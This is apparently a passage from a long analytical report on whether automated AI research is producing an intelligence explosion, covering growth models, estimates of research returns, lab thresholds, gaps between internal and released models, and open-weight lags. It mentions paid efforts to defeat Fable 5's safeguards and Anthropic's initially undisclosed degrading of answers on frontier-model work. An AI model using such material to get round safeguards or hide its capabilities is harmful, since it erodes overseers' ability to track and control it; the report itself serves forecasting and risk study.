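Cunningham and Rush found it somewhat puzzling that progress in algorithms had not sped up, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could improve on the best known result for each of five optimisation problems at trivial cost. They suggested four explanations for the differences between fields.

The simplest explanation is spending. Companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws, partly out of fear, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing them. Few people have a comparable reason to improve a chess program. But spending can't be the whole explanation, since nanoGPT participants have used a lot of AI and gained little from it so far.

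AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, either because labs trained it more heavily on them or because those problems are easier. One working attack is enough to prove a security flaw, and a computer can check a formal proof, but testing a training method takes repeated runs, and later methods have to improve on everything people have already found. The matrix exponent was barely moving before AI arrived, so the fact that it hasn't sped up is weak evidence about AI. If difficulty is the main reason, success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, and a feedback loop would be slower than one would expect from the autumn's proofs.

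Data quality is a third possibility. Gurobi releases one version a year, so its record didn't yet include any effect from 2026. In other records, imprecise dates can hide a change in the trend. METR's study also predates the stronger models of the autumn. Mathematics changed considerably within three months of the study's publication, and algorithms could too.

Finally, labs may be making discoveries they don't disclose. METR considered this quite plausible for methods that improve AI. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may be working with less capable assistants than the labs' own researchers use.

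The labs have published a few examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one frequently used calculation 23% faster, which reduced the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. GPT-5.6 helped OpenAI generate tokens over 15% more efficiently. It would take many such gains to double the pace of progress. If METR is right that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, either the important discoveries are still secret or AI is helping mainly in ways that these public contests don't measure, such as preparing data and running more experiments.

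## How large a speed-up would amount to an explosion?

In an explosion, each gain in AI makes the next arrive sooner, so one doubling of the pace leads to another. A single speed-up of any size is not enough. A lab that doubles its pace once and stays there reaches every later milestone in half the time but never gets any faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times its earlier pace is compatible with either a one-time speed-up or an explosion. Telling them apart requires a model of what keeps research going as the easy ideas run out.

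### The growth model

Eth and Davidson's paper for Forethought begins with a toy example. One automated researcher writes a paper a month on a fixed stock of chips, and two papers are enough to double the researcher's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but the problems get harder at a faster rate, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

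If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Economists describe the same contest with an equation. Let S be the quality of AI software, L the research effort and g the growth rate of S:

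**g is proportional to L^λ × S^(−β)**

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the coding share that Kwa called β. If both are 1, then to keep the same pace a lab has to double its effort each time its software doubles in quality.

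In this model, a one-time boost fades. Suppose a lab's research effort grows just fast enough to improve its software sixfold a year, and AI then makes all its researchers twice as productive, once. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, the pace doubles at first, but the lab also reaches the harder problems sooner. Half of the extra speed is gone after about four months. The lab eventually returns to its old pace, roughly seven months ahead of where it would have been. A doubling that lasts a year therefore requires AI's help, computing power or both to keep growing.

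After full automation, the thing that keeps growing is the software itself. Doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so L rises in proportion to S:

**g is proportional to S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)**

The returns to research effort, r, are λ ÷ β. Better software raises the growth rate if r is above 1 and lowers it if r is below 1.

The model also gives dates. A sixfold yearly gain, roughly what Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years, is a growth rate of 1.79 (the natural logarithm of 6). Since g is proportional to S^(λ − β), g itself grows at the rate (λ − β) × g. Solving that equation gives the pace after t years:

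**pace relative to the start = 1 ÷ (1 − (λ − β) × 1.79 × t)**

With λ = 1, a β of 2/3 gives r = 1.5 and a β of 1.25 gives r = 0.8. In the first case, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 1.5 years, when 1 − 0.6t has fallen to 0.1. In the second, the pace halves after about 2.2 years, when 1 + 0.45t has risen to 2.

| Time since full automation | Pace if r = 1.5 | Total software gain if r = 1.5 | Pace if r = 0.8 | Total software gain if r = 0.8 |
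|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.9-fold | 0.8 | 2.2-fold |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 15-fold | 0.7 | 4.4-fold |
| 18 months | 9.6 | About 890-fold | 0.6 | 7.8-fold |

These figures leave out the jump that full automation might bring at the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large the AI workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. It might need much more at first. The Forethought paper allows for AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought.

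Eth and Davidson guessed that automation would shorten the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. This sharp speed-up would happen whether r was above or below 1, so even a fizzle could look like an explosion for a while. Starting from a doubling time of one month and an r of 0.7, they calculated that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the last.

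### Is r above 1?

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) has the most widely used estimates. Chan and colleagues report that its central values of r in three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages across the three subfields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

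The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a fizzle. The Forethought paper lists earlier estimates by Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The spread suggests that r depends heavily on the field, and nobody knows which of these fields AI research will resemble once AI is doing it.

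The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas in the economic theory behind the model, λ is at most 1. One likely reason is that labs were also adding chips during the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, or from ideas that only help at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Even with r unchanged, lowering λ to 1 makes the wait for a tenfold pace 40% longer.

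Other weaknesses could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of paper authors to count researchers, so their result depends on where they drew the boundary of a field. The estimates measure how efficiently labs train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently labs run them. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one. Both choices would make the estimates too low.

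Economists have mostly tested the equation on fields growing by a few per cent a year, and growth in an explosion would be far faster. The evidence makes it a serious possibility that r is above 1, but it doesn't establish that r is above 1 by a safe margin.

### Experiments, stubborn tasks and training time

Researchers are the model's only input to research. But experiments also need computing power, and Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) examined whether this need would stop the feedback loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

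Better algorithms alone don't remove the limit that computing power places on experiments. Suppose a useful test of an idea needs a hundredth of the computing power used in the lab's biggest run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, both the test and the big run achieve more, but the lab's chips can still run only the same number of tests. If small experiments of a fixed size are enough, the same improvement doubles the number of experiments the lab can run. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, which supports the second case, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

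In Greenblatt's formula, the value r must exceed for progress to accelerate depends on whether better software increases the number of useful experiments. If that number stays fixed, only labour, which has an exponent of 0.55, grows with the software, so r must exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Almost all of Ho and Whitfill's range for r lies below 1.8. If better software multiplies experiments as well as researchers, the threshold stays at 1.

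Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up. If people keep 5% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at twentyfold, but halving the human share doubles the cap. Acceleration can therefore continue as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In a July 2026 paper on feedback loops in innovation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached a similar result for a model with automation in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

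Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. A shortage would be less of a problem for AI research than for most fields, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result is better. In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research while AI's abilities in other fields lag well behind.

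METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That is evidence against the speed-up ending early, but Anthropic can still buy more chips and hire more people, so it is only weak evidence about whether research would keep accelerating on fixed resources.

The last constraint is training time, which can be three months or more for a leading model. On the r = 1.5 path, software would be doubling every two weeks once the pace had risen tenfold, so a three-month training run would span more than six doublings. If each better model could be used in the research only after such a run, the tenfold pace would arrive after nearly three years instead of one and a half. Labs can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

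### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, focuses on how long each round takes. It starts from the growth equation's implication that, if r stays above 1, the curve becomes vertical after a finite time (1.7 years for the r = 1.5 path). Modellers generally expect something to interrupt the process before then, and Ord asks what would.

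His answer is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the curve can't become vertical, however large the steps are. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each step multiplies capability by more than the last.

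A curve can become vertical only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers that design computers take two years to double their speed, then one year, then six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. Ord proved that even a fixed gain at each step is enough to make the curve vertical when generation times shrink this way, but that no gain is large enough otherwise.

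Ord thinks generation times will eventually stop shrinking. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds but can't improve it indefinitely, better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment takes decades. He considers it quite plausible that progress will start as an exponential at human speed, speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. The acceleration would be temporary, but progress could still be extremely fast by the end of it. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

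If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, economists' usual model would imply a curve heading toward vertical. But the same figures fit a curve whose growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, which never becomes vertical. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. They can still be evidence for or against one.

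### Acceleration before full automation

A feedback loop could sustain itself while people still do some of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues, introduced in METR's *Notes* in July 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI is enough to speed up its own progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs" such as human labour and training compute. A software explosion can't start until the productivity gains from AI reach this threshold. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, write that the gains haven't reached it yet but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

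The growth model gives a rough estimate of such a threshold. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by only a%, with a below 1 because people still do part of the work. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(aλ − β), and progress accelerates if a exceeds 1 ÷ r.

| r | Smallest a for acceleration | Rise in research effort needed each time software doubles |
|---|---|---|
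| 1.9 | 0.53 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 59% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 78% |
| 0.8 | Impossible | Impossible |

Whether a speed-up amounts to an explosion depends on how fast uplift rises as the software improves, rather than on how high it is. A lab with an uplift of 3 could be in the early part of an explosion if that figure were climbing quickly enough. If a lab's uplift had stopped rising at 10, the lab would be slowing back toward its old pace.

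Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in March 2026 and, informally, at about 12 that autumn. With r at 1.5, a threefold rise in seven months would be enough to reach the threshold if software had been improving sixfold a year, but not if it had been improving twice as fast. These self-reports are very weak evidence, and they put Anthropic near the threshold at most.

### Thresholds in use

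Companies and forecasters need thresholds they can apply before anyone has measured r. According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra computing power or other inputs. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

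The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought a figure above two was plausible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These positions are compatible because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold matters less than whether the next measurement is 2 or 4.

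*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, used a higher threshold. It asked whether progress would become three times as fast, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

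Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave it 8%. Both groups also forecast what they would believe after various results.

- If AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts' median would barely move, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. For the superforecasters, that implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. For the experts, it is close to 1.
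- Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because many of them already expected it by 2027.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some of the superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even for a tenfold acceleration. Some superforecasters doubted that rapid progress in AI would overcome physical obstacles and human intervention, which is close to the argument for a diffusion-driven path.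 The survey had 18 participants, some of whom interpreted the questions differently, so it is better evidence of where people disagree than of how likely any outcome is.

The thresholds also differ in how much warning they give. The next table shows when the r = 1.5 path would cross each one, counting software alone and starting from a sixfold yearly gain.

| Threshold | Crossed after full automation | Pace at that moment |
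|---|---|---|
| Twice the old pace (Anthropic's factor) | 10 months | 2 times |
| Three times the old pace | 13 months | 3 times |
| Ten times the old pace (Chan and colleagues' example) | 18 months | 10 times |
| Six years of progress within two (the pilot survey) | 19 months | Almost 30 times |

The pilot's definition suits a forecasting question because it filters out brief jumps, but it would give warning too late. On this path, the pace would pass ten times the old one before two years' worth of data met the definition. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace, would be reached about eight months before the tenfold mark. This earlier warning would also bring more false alarms, because a new training method can double the pace without a feedback loop, as reasoning models nearly did in 2024.

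### Measuring whether a rise can sustain itself

A steeper capability index and the sharper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss both show that progress is faster, but they don't show whether that progress is self-reinforcing. Finding that out would require measuring the terms of the growth model and the factors it leaves out.

| Quantity | Reading that suggests a self-sustaining rise | Reading that suggests a temporary one |
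|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double, after allowing for growth in staff and chips | Each doubling is shorter than the last | One drop, then doublings lengthen again |
| Research effort needed for each doubling | Less than twice as much as for the last one | More than twice as much |
| Uplift as models improve | Keeps rising by more than the threshold for partial automation | Levels off |
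| Computing power needed for a useful experiment | Stays fixed or falls | Grows with the largest training runs |
| Work that only people can do | Keeps shrinking | Stays the same, and takes up more of the time |
| Generation time | Keeps falling | Stuck at a floor of several months |

The first row comes closest to a direct test, but labs keep adding chips and people, so using it requires an estimate of how much those additions contributed. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Without that split, researchers can't distinguish the effect of a high r from that of a large purchase of chips. Ord wants labs to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. He considers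 METR's time horizon a poor tool for this purpose because it could become infinite once AI did one kind of task with perfect reliability, even if AI still lacked other abilities.

These readings would also have to be precise. Six months after full automation, software would have improved 2.9-fold on the r = 1.5 path and 2.2-fold on the r = 0.8 path, a difference that errors in today's capability measures could easily hide. After a year, the gains would be 15-fold and 4.4-fold, which would be hard to confuse, but progress on the faster path would then be only six months from a tenfold speed-up.

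## Is the gap between internal and released models widening?

Those readings would have to come from the models companies use internally, which may be months ahead of anything the public can test. The size of that lead is also a proposed signpost. Toner and colleagues suggested that a company may keep its best model private for longer if automated research matters to its competitive advantage. They also expected faster research to widen the gap between the best public and private systems, which would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

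A company can still use a model after releasing it, though, so it has reason to withhold the model only if release has drawbacks. In an explosion, two drawbacks would grow. Chips that serve customers can't also run automated researchers, whose work might be worth more than the sales. Rivals could also use the model to speed up their own research, or train cheaper models on its answers (distillation). But sales also fund more chips, so an explosion makes withholding more likely but not certain. Even the company in *AI 2027* eventually releases a strong model.

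### Release lag and capability gap

The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its general release. The capability gap is the difference in index points between a company's best internal model and its best released one. If progress is steady, the average gap follows from the lag:

**capability gap = release lag × pace of progress**

The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index's pace after April 2024, about 17 points a year, and twice that pace.

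| Release lag | Gap at 17 points a year | Gap at 34 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 months | 5.7 points | 11.3 points |
| 8 months | 11.3 points | 22.7 points |

If companies keep releasing models four months late, doubling the pace of AI progress doubles the capability gap between internal and released models. Companies would have to halve the lag to keep the gap at 5.7 points. A wider gap may therefore only reflect the faster progress that capability indexes already measure, and so not be independent evidence of an explosion. A longer release lag is better evidence that companies are withholding models.

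The gap could still become very large without hoarding. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, a four-month lag makes the company's internal software about 1.8 times as efficient as the public's. In the growth model with r = 1.5, the same lag would produce a 3.3-fold difference a year after full automation and about a 25-fold difference after 18 months.

### When companies began using their leading models

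Companies rarely publish the date staff start using a model. The table combines Anthropic's dates with those in Epoch AI's list of models from May 2026, and adds the OpenAI model behind the October mathematics manuscripts.

| Model | In use inside the company | Access for others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | By 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it | General release on 16 April 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Selected partners from 7 April 2026 |
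| Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | By 8 May 2026 | Listed as unreleased that month |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (one model, two sets of limits) | Extensively before release | Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for everyone on 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (the same arrangement) | In pilot use before release | Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and Fable 5.1 for everyone on 1 September 2026 |
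| OpenAI's mathematics model | Before 6 October 2026 | Unreleased when OpenAI posted the manuscripts |

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of this gap. Anthropic's staff had access to it six weeks before the first partners did. The public got a comparable model 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model that it described as comparable or somewhat stronger, apart from its added safeguards. A lag of this size isn't unusual. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that companies use models internally for weeks or months before release.

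The dates for o3 and the mathematics model give only a minimum lag, because each company must have been using its model before announcing it. For o3, that minimum is almost four months. Most of the leading models that Epoch AI lists for early 2026, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, became available on the day their makers announced them, so the whole lag came before the announcement.

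Earlier lags were often longer. Redwood Research's essay *How useful is the information you get*, about what company insiders know, reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. These periods don't all start at the same stage, and a newly pretrained model needs further training before it is very useful, so they can't establish that the lag has shortened. But they give no sign that it has grown.

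The capability gap may have widened anyway. Before April 2024, the index rose about 4 points a year, so a ten-month lag would have meant a gap of about 3 points. At the later pace of 17 points a year, the 15 weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and Fable 5's release amounted to about 5 points. At twice that pace, 15 weeks would amount to about 10 points. These are averages, and an unusual model can be much further ahead. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, so its real lead was probably larger than 3 points.

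Frequent releases don't necessarily close the gap. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 was out by mid-November. If Anthropic's staff get each version 12 weeks early, they are always one version ahead.

A model known only through its results is even harder to place on the index. OpenAI's manuscripts were strong evidence that it had a model far better at mathematics than earlier ones, but a list of solved problems can't be converted into index points. Epoch AI's list has no index score for DeepMind's co-mathematician. Leaving out unreleased models can also make progress look slower. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, rose when METR added the newest ones.

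### Released models that hold something back

Access to one model can also vary by subject. When a customer asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or appears to be distilling the model, a separate AI system detects the request and passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, the public had essentially the same model as the selected partners.

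The limits on AI development are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model and its tests, lists safeguards against requests for help building frontier language models, such as setting up pretraining, connecting many chips for a training run, or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule does little to stop developers who are willing to break it.

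At launch, Anthropic didn't tell customers when these limits applied. Fable 5 still answered such requests, but Anthropic's interventions made the answers less useful. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that customers should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't, and Anthropic made the limits visible.

A restriction on 0.03% of traffic hardly matters to most customers, but it covers the work that would drive a feedback loop. It also shows that a company can sell a model while withholding the capabilities most useful to rivals trying to catch up. A general capability index would probably miss this kind of gap, because few benchmarks test whether a model can build a pretraining system. While the limits were secret, an outsider testing Fable 5 on such work could have mistaken a restricted model for a weak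 one.

Selective access is becoming more common in other ways. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* recorded which models arrived late in Europe or never arrived. Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Such delays have generally become rarer, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. But several models went only to selected organisations during those months, a change that a count of public releases would have missed.

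### Why else might a company wait?

A long lag has several possible causes, and most of them could occur on either path. Each should leave a different trace.

| Main reason for the delay | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety testing | The delay lasts about as long as the tests |
| Risk of misuse | The company limits dangerous subjects, trusts vetted users with more, and relaxes the limits as its filters improve |
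| Cost of serving the model | A high price at first, then general release of a cheaper version |
| Too few chips | Usage caps and waiting lists that ease as new data centres open |
| Government request | An order with a date, and access that returns when the government agrees |
| Strategic withholding | The delay continues after the other reasons have gone, while staff use the model heavily and research takes a growing share of the chips |

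Safety tests explain part of the wait for the public release of Mythos-class models. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, the company's first such review. A public release requires longer tests because strangers will try to get around the model's safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a general method of defeating the safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards such a method in a brief test.

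Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so the company gave it first to organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's own scaling policy didn't require this. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compares the decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic was responding to a specific danger, whereas OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because it couldn't foresee the model's effects.

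Anthropic's next steps fit the misuse explanation fairly well. It released Fable 5 nine weeks after giving partners Mythos Preview, and accepted safeguards that would block some harmless requests so that it could launch sooner. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work might go to the weaker model as a result. A company looking for an excuse to keep the model could have waited for better filters. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 announced that general users could now search source code for vulnerabilities, a loosening of the kind the misuse explanation predicts.

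The limits on AI development will be harder to interpret. If Anthropic relaxed its limits on biology and security but kept these, it could be protecting its lead, or it could be acting for the reason it gave, since rivals with weaker safeguards would still exist. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic gave the unrestricted model to outside researchers who don't compete with it, or to rivals that could show adequate safeguards.

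Cost and scarce chips also mattered. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so part of the wait may have been for a model that was cheaper to run. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to subscribers at no extra charge for two weeks, after which they would need to buy credits until the company had enough capacity. Customers who paid by use had full access from the first day. This rationing looks more like a result of limited capacity than a decision to keep the model internal.

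But a company's shortage of chips depends partly on how it chooses to use them. A company that gives half its chips to automated researchers will have fewer for customers, and can truthfully say it lacks capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but to tell whether research contributed to a shortage, outsiders would need to know how much of that computing went to customers and how much to research.

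Governments can also widen the gap suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's legal briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, explains that the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals using them. Anthropic later restored both models. Anyone tracking the release lag has to exclude such interruptions, because they don't reflect the company's own release decisions.

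Strategic withholding is the least likely explanation for the delay in spring 2026. A company has more reason to withhold a model the more it speeds up research, and Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was not yet dramatically accelerating AI research, although it held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model. That was the company's own judgement, however. Fable 5's release doesn't rule out withholding later models either. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that more capable models would arrive in the coming months, and a company may be willing to sell a model once its staff have moved to a newer one.

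A lag of six to fifteen weeks has so many ordinary causes that it is about as likely under gradual diffusion as in an intelligence explosion. If several companies' lags grew to a year after they had working filters and enough chips, and their staff kept using the unreleased models for research, that pattern would be much more likely in an explosion than under gradual diffusion.

### How competition shortens the lag

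According to Redwood Research's essay, companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition. Waiting to release a model is risky because the best released models from four companies scored within about 4 points of each other on Epoch AI's May list.

| Company | Best released model in the list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
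| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

At 17 points a year, 4 points is about three months of progress. A company that kept its best model private for that long could fall from first place to last in the market, lose customers, and have less money for the chips its research needs. (The scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact order means little.)

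This pressure depends on the race being close. A company far ahead of its rivals could sell an old model that still beat theirs and keep the new one for research. An explosion inside one company could produce such a lead, so competition would push it less to release models just when withholding them became most valuable. Short lags in a close race are therefore only weak evidence against an explosion later. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which come from different companies, topped Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so neither company had the released market to itself, but their unreleased models might be much further apart.

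### Open-weight models as a public measure

Developers publish the weights of open models, so anyone can run them and measure how far the best ones trail the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged three months, or about 7 index points. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the year so far, or 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

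The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Another method measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing the same score on a benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, applies this method to many benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. The method can give the wrong lag if nobody tested the model that actually passed the score first.

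The same analysis found that the open-weight lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. If Epoch AI's May figure understates the lag to the same degree, the true lag was closer to seven or eight months. The figure could also overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which may serve degraded versions.

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. This is longer than the May estimate, but it doesn't show that the lag has grown, because the May estimate covered general ability. The cybersecurity figure does suggest how long restricting a dangerous model can protect people. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.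 That was about six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for fear of similar attacks.

The open-weight lag can change for reasons unrelated to research automation. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Part of the lag may therefore reflect differences between the two countries, such as access to chips. The lag could also lengthen if a developer stopped publishing its weights or closed companies got better at blocking distillation.

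If closed companies pulled away because AI was speeding up their research, and they kept releasing their models, the open-weight gap should widen in index points and probably in months too. Between October and May it grew by only one month and one point, which is too little to distinguish from the effect of which models happened to come out. A serious limitation of the measure is that it compares open models only with the closed models that companies have released. If the leading companies stopped releasing models, open developers would catch up with the last ones released, and the measured lag would shrink while the real lag grew. A shrinking lag is therefore reassuring only if closed companies are still releasing their best models as promptly as before.

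## What do revenue, adoption and markets show?

In late 2026, AI could settle famous open problems in mathematics, but only about a quarter of American businesses used it. This lag between capability and use is about equally likely under gradual diffusion and an intelligence explosion, so its existence does little to distinguish them. People who expect gradual diffusion often cite the lag as support for their view, but *AI 2027*, which describes an intelligence explosion, also includes slow adoption.

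A widening gap is hardly better evidence because, as with unreleased models, faster progress in the labs widens it even if the lag in months or years stays the same. Changes in the lag are more informative.

| Feature of the lag | If institutions set the pace | If AI sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Years, even for tasks that AI already does well | Long at first, then short once AI can do whole jobs |
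| Change between model generations | Little | Shorter with each generation |
| Who fits AI into the organisation | Managers, consultants and engineers | Increasingly, AI itself |
| Spread beyond software | One industry at a time, over many years | Many industries at about the same time |

The patterns in the last column would count against the diffusion-driven path, but they wouldn't establish an intelligence explosion, because a very capable AI that human researchers had built without much help from AI could also spread quickly.

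### Revenue growth

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because customers seldom keep paying for something useless. The usual measure is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The run rate therefore grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 7.5-fold in 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely even double it in a year.

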